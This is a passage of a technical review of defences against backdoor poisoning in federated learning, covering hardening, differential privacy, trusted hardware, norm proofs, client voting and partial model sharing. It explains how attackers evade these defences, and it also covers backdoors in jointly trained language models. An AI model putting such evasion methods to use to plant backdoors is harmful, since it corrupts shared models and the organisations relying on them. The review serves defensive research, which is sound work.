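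When nine out of ten clients are malicious, an honest client might do just as well by training on its own. The experiments compared SPFL only with other federated methods, so they can't rule this out.

The teacher's reliability also depends on when and how often its client takes part. In the tests, all ten clients took part from the first round, starting from an untrained model. A client that joins later would have to build its first teacher from a shared model that may already contain the backdoor. A client that takes part only once, as a phone might, has no previous round to learn from.

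### Optimised triggers

FLIP failed completely against A3FL, which is the clearest evidence on whether hardening carries over to optimised triggers. In *A3FL*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier attacks for choosing triggers without considering how the shared model would change in training. Their attacker simulates hardening in advance, tuning the trigger so that it still works on a model being trained to unlearn it.

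FLIP's trigger inversion won't necessarily find the attacker's trigger. Many different patches may cause the model to misclassify the same images, and inversion returns only one of them. Training the model to resist that patch can leave it vulnerable to the others.

The result comes from a competitor's tests, in which FLIP did not reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy by 6.5 points in its original experiments, so Yan's team may have run a milder version, perhaps without rejection. On Fashion-MNIST, with 30% of the clients malicious, FLIP held A3FL's success rate to 15.4% on average, but the peak was 94.4%. CerP, an attack in which malicious clients coordinate to keep their updates inconspicuous, succeeded every time.

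FedBAP's 2.4% against A3FL shows that hardening can stop an optimised trigger under some conditions. All the triggers in its main tests were 5×5-pixel patches. Once clients have agreed where the patch goes, they can train the model to ignore that area whatever its colours, so tuning the colours no longer helps the attacker much.

FedBAP computes its mask only once, in the round when the defence starts, so it might not protect against an attacker who waits for that round to pass and then moves the patch to another corner. Yan and colleagues did not test this. Some attacks generate a new trigger for every image, leaving no single patch to find. The experiments on these four defences did not include IBA, which defeated nearly every server rule in BackFed.

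### Triggers that occur naturally

Natural features are even harder to recover by inversion. The stamping formula uses a mask in a fixed position, but a feature such as a green car can appear anywhere in the picture and at any size. A mask large enough to cover all the possibilities would incur such a large penalty that the search would return some smaller, unrelated patch instead.

Zhang's team limited FLIP to fixed patches and left reflections, combinations of ordinary objects and other changing triggers to future work. The experiments on patching, FedBAP and SPFL also used artificial patterns. In theory, SPFL has the best chance against other kinds of trigger because it needs no description of the trigger, but its attention maps can correct the student model only on images that the client has. If no honest client has photographs of green cars, the student may never be trained on one. If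 some do, ordinary training on the correct labels already works against the backdoor.

Inversion would need a different kind of search for text, because one word can't be gradually turned into another the way a grey pixel can be turned white. *ProtegoFed* (2026) deals with backdoors in federated instruction tuning, in which organisations jointly train a language model to follow instructions. Its clients remove poisoned examples from their own data. It assumes that all the organisations are honest and hold some bad data without knowing it, and it leaves malicious clients to a separate filter at the server.

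## What if malicious clients ignore the defence?

A client-side defence runs on machines that the server's operator does not control, and the attacker owns some of them. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, object to client-side defences for this reason. Such defences assume that clients will train as instructed, but an attacker can refuse.

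The paper also raises a problem for honest clients, whose defence can conflict with a term that many federations already add to each client's training to cope with non-IID data. FedProx, for example, penalises a client for moving its model far from the shared one. If the shared model is backdoored, this penalty pulls honest clients' models towards it while the defence pushes them away.

Huang and colleagues' alternative runs mostly at the server, but it also needs honest clients. Each client estimates how much every weight matters for its own data and sends these importance values with its model. The server multiplies each update by its importance values, measures how far the result is from the average, and discards the clients whose results are furthest away. The published algorithm does not check the importance values, so a malicious client could calculate them from clean images or invent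 values that make its update look ordinary.

### What changes when the attacker refuses

Hardening works through the updates of honest clients, so it does not need malicious clients to cooperate. In FLIP's main tests, the malicious clients did not harden the model, so the results given earlier already cover this case. Hardening does need enough honest clients that run it and hold suitable data. The same is true of FL-WBC, in which honest clients add noise to their own copies of the model.

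An attacker can do more than refuse, of course, as when FLIP's attackers trained against the hardening and lowered the model's clean accuracy.

Refusal matters much more if the defence is a limit on the size of updates, because such a limit protects the model only if it applies to the attacker's updates too. If ten clients agree to shrink any update longer than 0.10, and one of them is an attacker who sends an update of length 1.00 anyway, that update still moves the average by 1.00/10 = 0.10, exactly as it would with no agreement. The agreement only shortens honest updates that might have opposed the attacker's.

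### How many clients have to take part?

Honest clients may also fail to run a defence, perhaps because their phones are too slow or their software is out of date. A simple calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much this matters.

Suppose that a defended client halves the backdoor's trace in each round, and that every other client leaves it unchanged. If 40% of clients run the defence, the averaged model keeps

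0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 1 = 0.8

of the trace. Each round therefore removes 20%, and the trace halves in about three rounds. In general, if a share a of the clients runs the defence, a fraction 1 − a/2 of the trace remains after a round.

If the attacker stays and adds c every round, the trace levels off at 2c/a, where each round removes as much as the attacker adds. The table shows both cases.

| Share of clients running the defence | Trace left after one round | Rounds to halve the trace | Final level if the attacker adds c per round |
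|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 13.5 | 20c |
| 40% | 80% | 3.1 | 5c |
| 70% | 65% | 1.6 | 2.9c |
| 90% | 55% | 1.2 | 2.2c |

Even if only 10% of clients adopt the defence, it removes the backdoor fairly soon after the attacker leaves. Low adoption matters more if the attacker stays, because the trace of the backdoor then settles at nine times the level it would reach with 90% adoption.

The example is pessimistic because it leaves out ordinary training, which also weakens some backdoors. But it also makes the optimistic assumption that every defended client can reduce the trace. If the backdoor concerns rare inputs, most defended clients may have no relevant data.

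Adoption by honest clients also doesn't limit c. These clients remove the same share of the backdoor whatever its size, so an attacker who sends an update ten times as large leaves ten times the trace. To cap c, the federation needs a limit that the attacker cannot avoid.

### Differential privacy on the client and at the server

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a result. Its main purpose is to stop a model from revealing its training data, but it should also limit what a malicious client can achieve. Formally, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes A,

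P[M(D₁) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₂) ∈ A] + δ

A small ε means adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The δ allows for a small chance of exceeding that limit. Training methods meet this condition by clipping each contribution to limit its influence, then adding random noise to hide the influence that remains.

In local differential privacy, each client limits the length of each example's gradient during training, averages the gradients and adds noise before updating its model. In central differential privacy, the server limits the length of each client's update, averages the updates and adds noise to the result. Clients then have to trust the server with their updates and trust it to add the noise.

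The local guarantee covers only one record, which is little help against a client whose records are all poisoned, while the central guarantee covers everything a client contributes. With ε = 3, one client can make any outcome at most e³, or about 20, times as likely. If the model had a 1% chance of ending up with the backdoor anyway, one attacker could raise that to at most about 20%. For two attackers working together, the factor is e⁶, or about 400, so the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Any protection against several attackers therefore has to be shown by experiment.

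Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) tested both versions in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. In their first experiments, one attacker took part in each of 300 rounds. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, they used 2,400 clients with 100 images each, of which 24 trained per round. The trigger was a single white pixel. For CIFAR-10, ten of 100 clients trained per round, and the attacker taught the model to label red cars as cats. The table gives the results in per cent. Where it lists two values of ε, the first is for EMNIST and the second for CIFAR-10.

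| Defence | EMNIST, attack success | EMNIST, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 92 | 90 | 84 |
| Local, ε = 3 / 2.5 | 10 | 62 | 10 | 67 |
| Local, ε = 7.5 / 7 | 47 | 82 | 43 | 79 |
| Central, ε = 3 / 2.8 | 6 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Central, ε = 8 / 6 | 38 | 83 | 48 | 82 |

Central differential privacy did better than local differential privacy at the lower values of ε and reduced clean accuracy less. The local version lowered accuracy on EMNIST by 30 points at ε = 3, which few operators would accept.

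The paper concludes that both versions stop backdoors better than norm clipping does, but this depends on the clipping bound. On EMNIST, clipping alone left the attack success rate at 37% with a bound of 5. A bound of 3 cut it to 7% and kept clean accuracy at around 90%. That is almost the same protection as central differential privacy at ε = 3, with 12 points more accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping at the only bound tested left the attack success rate at 26%, so the noise may have added some protection there.

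A text model was harder to protect. The team also trained a word predictor on comments from 51,548 Reddit users, with three chosen sentences as backdoors. Central differential privacy reduced the backdoors' success rate from 78–83% to 39–50%, and local differential privacy reduced it to 43–55%.

These results for the local version assume that the attackers clip and add noise like everyone else. In a second set of experiments, Naseri and colleagues let the attackers skip both. On EMNIST with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, the attack succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and 35% when all the clients clipped and added noise. When only the honest clients did so, the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. Clean accuracy still fell, from about 96% to 76%.

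Naseri's team explains that noise and clipping restrict what an honest client can learn, so a client that skips them has more influence on the average. If clipping halves the honest updates, for example, an attacker's full-sized update counts for twice as much relative to them. An operator who asks clients to protect the model this way may therefore lose accuracy and also help the attacker.

Central differential privacy avoids this problem only if the server clips the updates. The paper's text assigns clipping to the server, but its pseudocode puts it in the client's training routine, where a malicious client could skip it. A system that followed the pseudocode would lose the protection against enlarged updates.

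### Running the defence in trusted hardware

A federation can try to detect clients that skip the defence by having them train in a trusted execution environment, where the processor signs a statement of which code it ran. The server checks the signature and accepts an update only if the expected training program produced it.

*FL-PBM*, the data-cleaning defence mentioned earlier, depends on such an environment. The client works through its images class by class:

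1. It adds a harmless mark to the images as a common baseline, then reduces each image to a few numbers that capture the main differences between them.
2. It sorts the images into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. It accepts the split only if the clusters are very clearly separated.
3. It removes the harmless mark and discards the suspicious images. From what these images have in common, it estimates where the trigger is.
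4. It blurs that area in the remaining images that most resemble the discarded ones, then trains on the result.

In the tests, 30% of the clients in each round were malicious and had poisoned 30% to 70% of the images in the class they attacked. The trigger was a half-transparent triangle in the corner of a traffic sign. On uneven data, attack success ended near 0% on both traffic-sign datasets, with clean accuracy between about 86% and 90%. Under plain averaging, the attacks succeeded around 90% of the time or more.

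Only malicious clients had poisoned images, so the filter must have worked by running on the attackers' machines. The results therefore show what happens when attackers clean their own data. Without trusted hardware, an attacker would skip the filter, and the honest clients would have no poisoned images to remove.

The paper assumes that every client has this hardware, but its experiments don't use it, and it reports no running times or memory needs for it. Filtering, training and signing the update would all have to happen inside the protected area. If the client filtered its data inside and trained outside, an attacker could swap the poisoned images back in before training. The federation would also have to exclude any client whose device couldn't run all three steps inside the protected area.

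Even then, the hardware guarantees only which code runs. The attacker still chooses the data, and the filter assumes that poisoned images are a minority within their class. Suppose a client has 100 images in each class and relabels 70 stop signs as speed limits. The speed-limit class then has 170 images, of which 70 are poisoned, so the filter looks for poisoned images in the right cluster. If the client instead relabels 70 images from each of three classes as speed limits, the poisoned images outnumber the real ones by 210 to 100. The filter might then discard the real speed limits and keep the poisoned ones. *FL-PBM* does not report a test of this.

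Trusted hardware could also enforce other client-side defences, such as hardening or the training settings that Lachnit and Karame recommend. Gboard's newer system trains on Google's servers, so phones don't need such hardware.

### Why secure aggregation blocks most robust rules

A server that sees clients' updates can limit the attacker without special hardware on the clients, but secure aggregation hides those updates. In the earlier example, Ana's number was 3 and Ben's was 5, but the server received 23 and −15. The received numbers still add up to 8, but they are 38 apart instead of 2, and Ben's is smaller than Ana's.

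Secure aggregation makes most robust rules unusable because they require access to individual updates. The median and the trimmed mean sort the updates, Krum measures the distances between them, and clipping measures their lengths. The masks cancel only when the server adds all the updates together, and it can't then remove one client's contribution from the sum.

In principle, clients and server could use secure multi-party computation to compute a median or a Krum score jointly without revealing the inputs. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider its overhead prohibitive for such rules. The BREA system does run Multi-Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of clients' updates, and its overhead grows roughly with the cube of the number of clients.

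Operators therefore have to choose between hiding the updates, which rules out most robust aggregation as a defence against backdoors, and inspecting them, which risks leaking what clients typed. A rule that applies to each update separately partly resolves this conflict, because a client can prove that its update follows the rule without revealing the update.

### Proving that an update is small

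The natural candidate is a limit on the update's norm. RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, has clients prove that they respect the limit by means of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A round has four steps:

1. The client rounds the change in each weight to a whole number in a small range, such as 8 bits.
2. It sends a commitment to each number. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because the server cannot see the number and the client cannot change it later.
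3. It attaches a proof that the sealed numbers stay within the bound.
4. The server checks the proofs and adds up the commitments. Because of how the commitments work, their total opens to the sum of the updates and nothing more.

RoFL can enforce two kinds of bound, one on the largest change in any weight and one on the length of the whole update. If an update changes only two weights, by 0.3 and 0.4, the largest change is 0.4 and the length is 0.5.

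Cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at some large number, as a clock does at twelve, and a malicious client could exploit this to cheat a proof about length. If the arithmetic wrapped at 100, a change of 10 would have a square of 100, which counts as 0, so a huge update could pass as a tiny one. The client therefore also proves that every number is small enough not to wrap.

All this takes a lot of computing. For a model with 262,000 weights, a client with 16 virtual processors needed 157 seconds to prove the length of its update, and a client with two needed 514 seconds. Each client sent 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as the plain update. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client.

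Spot checks save clients time. The server waits until the client has committed to its update, then asks for proofs about a random sample of the weights. Lycklama's team assumes that a useful attack has to exceed the bound in at least 0.5% of the weights. If so, about 3,700 checks leave a one in 100 million chance of missing such an attack. For the bound on the largest change, spot checks cut the client's time from 154 to 9 seconds.

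But if only 26 of the 262,000 weights exceeded the bound, the same number of checks would miss all of them about 69% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attack confined to so few weights would have to be very sophisticated. Spot checks do not work for an update's length, because one unchecked number could wrap around and hide an update of any size.

In complete training runs with 48 clients, a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 weights took 57 minutes to train under ordinary secure aggregation. The team estimates that the same training would take about 100 hours with full proofs of length, and just under six hours with spot checks on the largest change. For a text model that was already slow to train, spot checks added only about 30% to the training time.

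### Systems that remove the offending update

Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, point out that RoFL can detect an invalid update but can't remove it from the sum, so the server has to abandon the round. A single malicious client could then stop training by deliberately sending an invalid update every round.

EIFFeL solves this by splitting each update into shares. For example, to share the number 7, a client could choose the line 7 + 3x and give three neighbours one value each: 10 (at x = 1), 13 (at x = 2) and 16 (at x = 3). Any two neighbours can work out the line and recover the 7, but one alone learns nothing about it. EIFFeL uses curves that take more points to work out, so that the malicious clients cannot recover an honest update even if they pool their shares.

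The clients use the shares to check one another's proofs, under the server's supervision. They then add up only the shares of valid updates and send the totals to the server. The method works if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious. It can also enforce other rules that judge one update at a time, such as a limit on an update's similarity to the previous round's update. In the tests, the researchers set these rules' thresholds using 10,000 public images, which a server may not have.

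The time and data transfer needed rise with the number of weights and with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients, a tenth of them malicious, and updates of 1,000 numbers, a round took 2.4 seconds. With 10,000 numbers, it took 20.5 seconds and each client transferred 132 megabytes. At that rate, each client would have to transfer about 3.6 gigabytes per round for the CIFAR-10 model's 273,000 weights. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues instead compressed that model's updates to 10,000 numbers, which lowered accuracy by about 7%.

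*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) cut the computation for updates of 250,000 numbers to below 80 seconds per client. One version of ACORN only detects invalid updates, while another removes them. With 1,000 clients, the version that removes them needs about 9 to 13 exchanges of messages between server and clients for each sum. This matters with phones, because the server has to wait for slow ones at every exchange.

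*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to three exchanges, however many clients take part. Clients encrypt their updates, the server adds them up, and a sample of clients helps decrypt only the total. Each client does about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN, but computing a sum is up to 8.9 times faster overall because there is less waiting. The tests assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out. Privacy also depends on the server following the protocol, though it may try to infer clients' data from what it receives.

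| System | Size of update | Client's computing time | Client's data | Removes invalid updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, length | 262,000 | 157 s | 75 MB | No |
| RoFL, largest change, spot checks | 262,000 | 9 s | about 51 MB | No |
| EIFFeL, 100 clients | 10,000 | about 11 s | 132 MB | Yes |
| ACORN | 250,000 | under 80 s | – | In one version |
| Armadillo | – | about 1.6 times ACORN's | – | Yes |

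The times come from different machines and tests, so they give only a rough idea of which system is fastest. Even the largest model in RoFL's tests, with 818,000 weights, is tiny by current standards. Since the proofs grow with the number of weights, clients training a model with a billion weights would need a way to send much smaller updates.

In the newest systems, groups of participants check the updates. In *NOMAI* (2026), committees hold shares of each client's gradient and test it, for example against a norm bound, before adding it to the total. In *SLVR* (2025), several parties jointly calculate the median norm of the updates without revealing any individual norm, then use a multiple of that median as the bound.

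*SLVR* also tests each client's model on other clients' private data and compares its accuracy with that of the previous shared model. This should catch an attacker who wants to ruin the shared model's accuracy. But a well-made backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary data intact, so it would pass unless some test images happened to carry the trigger.

### Small malicious updates still pass

A norm proof shows only that an update is small. An attacker who stays within the bound can send a valid proof, so all these systems share norm clipping's weakness against repeated attacks. *NOMAI* states that a gradient counts as correct whenever it passes the chosen test.

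Lycklama and colleagues measured how well attacks still work under such a bound. They set it at 1.5 times the median update length, so it tightened as training converged. Clients reported the lengths of their updates openly, which reveals little about their data, and the median stays reliable if fewer than half of them report falsely. One attacker took part in every round, among 30 clients on handwritten digits and 40 on CIFAR-10.

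The bound stopped every enlarged single-shot attack. It also kept the success rate of repeated attacks below 10% when they targeted common inputs, such as making the model read ordinary 7s as 1s. It was less effective for rare inputs. A backdoor for European-style 7s reached 50% success after 75 rounds, and one for Southwest Airlines planes reached 50% after 500.

Honest updates barely oppose the attacker's, as with the edge-case attacks described earlier, so a small change in each round is enough. Artificial triggers have the same advantage because no honest client's data contains them. When the researchers added a pixel pattern to the common inputs, the backdoor's accuracy rose by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on CIFAR-10, despite the bound.

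Backdoors also succeed more often when the attacker controls more clients. When the attacker controlled just over a quarter of the clients in each round, even the backdoor for ordinary 7s succeeded more than half the time. In many of these tests, attackers who only trained on false labels did nearly as well as those who manipulated their updates directly. Attackers using false labels could run the prescribed training program, respect the bound and honestly prove that they had done so, and the model would still learn the backdoor.

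Lycklama's team still considers norm bounds worth enforcing, because a single-shot attack needs only one compromised phone, selected once, whereas a repeated attack on a large federation would need more than 1% of all clients, perhaps hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument is reasonable for a phone keyboard, but it fails for ten hospitals that all train in every round, since a single malicious hospital can push the model in the same direction each time.

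## Do client-side and server-side defences work better together?

A server rule can limit what an attacker adds to the model, and honest clients can remove some of what gets through, so there is a good case for using both.

Suppose an attacker adds one unit of backdoor to the model in each round, and honest training removes 10% of the backdoor present. The backdoor grows to 10 units, where the amount removed equals the amount added. A server rule that blocks three quarters of each addition lowers this level to 2.5 units, and a client-side defence that raises the removal rate to 50% lowers it to 2. With both, the level is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 units, provided that neither defence weakens the other.

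Removal matters most when training lasts a long time. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes "backdoor leakage", in which a defence's small errors add up until a continuously trained model has a working backdoor. In the example, a rule that blocks 99% of each addition would still let in a full unit over 100 rounds if honest training removed nothing.

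### How one defence can undo the other

Robust aggregation on the server limits the influence of unusual updates, and a client-side defence can make honest updates unusual. Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight being too high. Of ten clients, three run a defence and lower the weight by 0.05, six honest clients without the defence leave it unchanged, and the attacker raises it by 0.02. The plain average is (−0.15 + 0.02)/10 = −0.013, which weakens the backdoor. The median is 0, so the three clients' corrections have no effect. A defence that works under plain averaging when few clients use it may therefore need a majority of clients to use it under the median.

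Other pairs of defences could conflict in similar ways:

- Random noise on the clients spreads honest updates further apart, which gives a malicious update more room to hide among them.
- FedBAP makes hardening stronger by increasing honest clients' training steps. A server that clips long updates would cut them back again.
- Hardening that starts halfway through training may suddenly change which images the model gets wrong, and some server rules treat such a change as a sign of an attack.

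Few studies test these conflicts directly. Fenaux and colleagues argue for combining defences that do not interfere with each other, but both of the layers they tested, screening and retraining, ran on the server. The earlier results for client-side defences are mixed. LeadFL often made server rules effective where they had failed, but adding the median to FL-WBC brought no clear benefit.

### FedDefender on top of six server rules

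*FedDefender* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest test of a client-side defence with different server rules. Its method changes honest clients' training in two ways.

The first is a local meta-update, which trains the model to give correct answers even after a harmful training step. For each batch of images, the client does the following:

1. It makes a copy of the batch with some wrong labels. Each image takes the label of one of the ten images that the model represents most similarly. Most of these belong to the same class, so only about 5% to 20% of the labels end up wrong.
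2. It takes one training step on the wrong labels, which moves the weights from w to a worse position w̃.
3. It computes the gradient for the correct labels at w̃, but applies it to the original weights: w′ = w − η·g(w̃).

The client uses the damaged weights w̃ only to compute the gradient, then discards them. Unlike FL-WBC, the method does not add random noise to the weights the client sends.

The second change is distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Here the client's model learns from the shared model, which may be corrupted, so the client mixes the shared model's answer F with the true label y:

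target = (1 − α)·y + α·F

The weight α is the cosine similarity between the two. For example, suppose an image shows a frog and there are three classes, so y is (1, 0, 0). If the shared model gives frog a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, α is 0.98 and the client relies almost entirely on the shared model. If the shared model gives frog 10% and ship 80%, α falls to 0.12 and the true label dominates. (This leaves out a step that adjusts the shared model's confidence.)

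The client uses these targets to train a small extra classifier attached to the middle of its network, because later layers pick up false information more easily. Another loss term then brings the main classifier's outputs closer to those of the extra one.

Park's team tested the method on uneven data with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Ten clients trained in each of 100 rounds. In one attack, the malicious clients trained on randomly changed labels. In another, called LIE, they used the average and spread of honest updates to craft small harmful changes. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, over the last five rounds.

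| Server rule | Changed labels, rule alone | Changed labels, with FedDefender | LIE, rule alone | LIE, with FedDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 68.8 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| Median | 62.0 | 73.0 | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.5 | 81.1 | 39.2 | 42.9 |
| Norm bound | 67.4 | 74.1 | 12.3 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.1 | 81.9 | 41.5 | 46.3 |
| ResidualBase | 73.6 | 79.3 | 74.5 | 83.2 |

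ResidualBase gives less weight to values far from a robust estimate of what most clients sent. The norm bound here discards updates that exceed it instead of shortening them.

FedDefender improved accuracy with every server rule, but some rules made it less accurate than it was with plain averaging. Against changed labels, FedDefender with Multi-Krum was the best combination, 3.7 points better than FedDefender with plain averaging. Using the median instead of plain averaging lowered FedDefender's accuracy by 5.2 points. Against LIE, adding Multi-Krum to FedDefender lowered accuracy by 33 points. Multi-Krum caused a similar drop without FedDefender, so the rule itself seems to be the cause, rather than a conflict between the two defences.

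The headline gains of 17% to 20% appear to be relative. On FEMNIST, for example, accuracy under plain averaging rose by about three percentage points, from 18.9% to 22.1%, which is a relative gain of 17%.

Much of the improvement may also be unrelated to the attack. With Multi-Krum, FedDefender added 6.6 points when 10% of the clients were malicious and 5.5 points when 25% were, but a method that mainly counters attackers should help more as their number grows. Distillation also keeps the models of clients with uneven data from diverging, which would raise accuracy with or without an attack.

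Park and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which try to make the whole model worse, so their results may not carry over to backdoors. A backdoored model classifies clean images correctly, so α would be close to 1 and the client would learn from the corrupted model with hardly any correction. SPFL had the same problem when its clients compared only the models' answers.

The meta-update also steers the model toward flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights do little harm. This helps against an attacker who wants to ruin accuracy, but it might make a backdoor last longer, because honest training removes a backdoor's trace only in directions where the loss is curved.

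*FedDefender* by Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023) describes a different method with the same name, so results for one are not evidence for the other. This second method does address backdoors. It uses differential testing, which gives the same inputs to several clients' models and compares their responses.

### Clients as testers of the combined model

Clients can also help the server decide what to accept, since they have data on which to test a model. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, have clients test each new model and vote on it:

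1. The server combines the updates as usual, under secure aggregation if it wants.
2. It sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the last 21 accepted models.
3. Each client runs the models on its own data. For every class, it measures how often a model misses images of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other images to it.
4. The client looks at how these error rates changed from each model to the next. If the latest change is more of an outlier than recent ones were, it votes to reject the new model.
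5. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

The clients do not need to know the trigger. The method assumes that planting a backdoor changes the model's ordinary errors in one or two classes.

The tests used single-shot attacks with enlarged updates on a nearly trained model. With q set to 5, the voters caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. None of the voters had images with the backdoor feature. When the server ran the same check on its own small dataset, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean models, so using many clients' data reduced wrong rejections.

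BaFFLe's ability to detect attacks depended heavily on the number of past models. With 11 instead of 21, it missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 31, the voters missed 60% of attacks in one CIFAR-10 configuration. An operator without known attacks to test against would have trouble finding the right number.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and sent only updates that passed the check on its own data. The voters missed at most one in nine of these attacks, because the attacker could not predict how the model would behave on other clients' data.

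Malicious voters can approve a backdoored model or reject a clean one. Suppose three of ten voters are malicious and four of the seven honest ones notice a backdoor. If rejecting a model takes four votes (q = 4), those four honest voters can reject the backdoored model, and the three malicious voters cannot block a clean model by themselves. But if one honest voter mistakenly votes with them against a clean model, it is rejected.

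The BaFFLe paper estimates that its defence can tolerate three liars among ten voters when 40% to 50% of honest voters miss an attack. This estimate ignores honest voters who reject clean models by mistake. Under the paper's stricter condition, which accounts for them, the defence can tolerate only one liar if 40% of honest voters miss attacks and 40% reject clean models. If both rates are 50%, no rejection threshold q works. The real limit is probably between one and three, since honest voters seem to reject clean models only rarely. Both figures are calculated, as the experiments did not include lying voters.

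Repeated attacks are harder for BaFFLe to handle because it can reject only a whole round. In BackFed's continuous attack, about two thirds of the rounds include a malicious update. Even if the voters caught every one, the server would have to discard most of its training rounds. An attacker might also change the error rates so gradually that each accepted model makes the next one look normal.

### Clients as testers of one another's models

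*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) avoids discarding whole rounds by having clients test each returned model separately. This would normally let clients see one another's updates, so the tests run inside trusted execution environments on the clients and the server. The code there tests a model on a client's data without letting the client read the model.

CrowdGuard examines the outputs of every layer of the network, not just the final answer, because planting a backdoor should alter some of the computation even if the attacker keeps the model's answers on clean images unchanged. For each image, the client's protected code measures how far a model's layer outputs are from those of the old shared model, then divides by the same distance for the client's own model. It subtracts 1 from this ratio and squares the result, keeping the sign, which makes large differences stand out.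 If the client's own model and another model both moved by 0.2, the score is 0. If the other moved by 0.5, the ratio is 2.5 and the score is 1.5² = 2.25.

The code reduces the scores to one number per model and tests whether the numbers above and below the median are spread the same way. If not, it splits the models into two groups, marks the smaller group as suspicious and repeats the test on the rest. The client then sends the server a list of which models to accept and reject.

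Malicious clients can still cast false votes by feeding false data to the inspection code, which would make simple majority voting fragile. Suppose 9 of 20 clients are malicious and approve every model. If one of the 11 honest clients overlooks a backdoored model, only 10 clients vote to reject it, which is not a majority.

CrowdGuard's server instead compares whole lists of votes. It divides the lists into two groups by similarity, discards the smaller group, and adopts the most common list in the larger one. In a test with one mistaken honest voter, majority voting caught eight of the nine backdoored models, while CrowdGuard's rule caught all nine. It also did so with two mistaken honest voters, and when the malicious clients split into one group that approved everything and another that rejected everything. The tests did not cover more than two mistaken honest voters, and the rule fails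 if malicious clients are in the majority.

In the main test, on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, CrowdGuard removed all nine malicious models and kept all eleven honest ones. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 0%, and clean accuracy was 62.0%, the same as without an attack. With Krum, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. Rieger and colleagues report the same perfect detection in almost every other setting, including with attackers who trained their models to look ordinary. The exception was the first round of training from scratch, when CrowdGuard accepted every model but the backdoor did not take effect.

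They also tested BaFFLe against an attacker who disguised its update in this way, and the backdoor reached 80% despite the voting. They attribute this to BaFFLe checking only the model's final answers. The test comes from a competitor, but it is a reason not to rely on BaFFLe's own results against enlarged updates.

CrowdGuard's perfect scores also call for some caution, because every malicious model in the tests had fully learned the backdoor, with a local success rate of 100%. Rieger's team found that when attackers disguised themselves more heavily, their backdoor was too weak to survive averaging. That reasoning applies to a single round, which is also what the main comparison measured. A weak backdoor that passes inspection in every round could still build up. The tests left out optimised triggers too, and these may need so little change to the model that clean images would not reveal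 the backdoor.

### Sharing only part of the model

Clients and server can also agree to share less, so that a malicious client has fewer ways to influence the others. In *Lockdown*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) first tried to remove a backdoor by deleting suspicious weights from a finished federated model. Reducing the attack success rate to about 30% meant deleting so many weights that clean accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points. The backdoor's weights looked too much like the others, which they attribute to malicious and honest clients training all the same weights.

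Lockdown therefore restricts each client to a part of the model, typically a quarter of the weights. All clients usually start with the same randomly chosen part. After each round, a client drops some of the smallest weights in its part, and before the next round it adds those that matter most for its own data, so the clients' parts gradually diverge. At the end, the server counts how many clients kept each weight and zeroes any weight kept by fewer clients than a set threshold. With 20 clients and a threshold of ten, for example, the server zeroes a weight that only four malicious clients kept.

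On uneven data, Lockdown cut the attack success rate by 83% and clean accuracy by only 2.7%. Krum cut the attack success rate by 86.1% but also cut clean accuracy by 43.6%. Lockdown also reduced the data clients sent and received by about three quarters.

The final vote depends on honest clients needing mostly the same weights. An attacker who knew which weights would survive could put the backdoor in them. The Lockdown paper reports that this attack succeeds, but describes it as unrealistic because the attacker would need information about other clients' choices. Even without this attack, the vote may fail if honest clients' data differs enough.

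*DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case, in which clients have the same classes but their images look different. One dataset, PACS, contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. With 40% of clients malicious, attacks on Lockdown succeeded 54.0% of the time on PACS, and clean accuracy was only 39.0%.

DoBlock goes further than Lockdown by keeping each client's classifier out of aggregation. Clients send the server only a small network, the "domain infuser", which changes the style of an image, such as its brightness or texture, before it reaches the classifier. In each round, a client first trains the infuser while its classifier stays fixed. It then trains the classifier on its own images, adding versions restyled by the infuser about half the time. The server averages the clients' infusers.

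| Method | Attack success, digits | Clean accuracy, digits | Attack success, PACS | Clean accuracy, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| FLAME | 95.9% | 76.2% | 100.0% | 78.4% |
| Lockdown | 32.1% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 39.0% |
| DoBlock | 0.7% | 90.2% | 2.2% | 92.3% |

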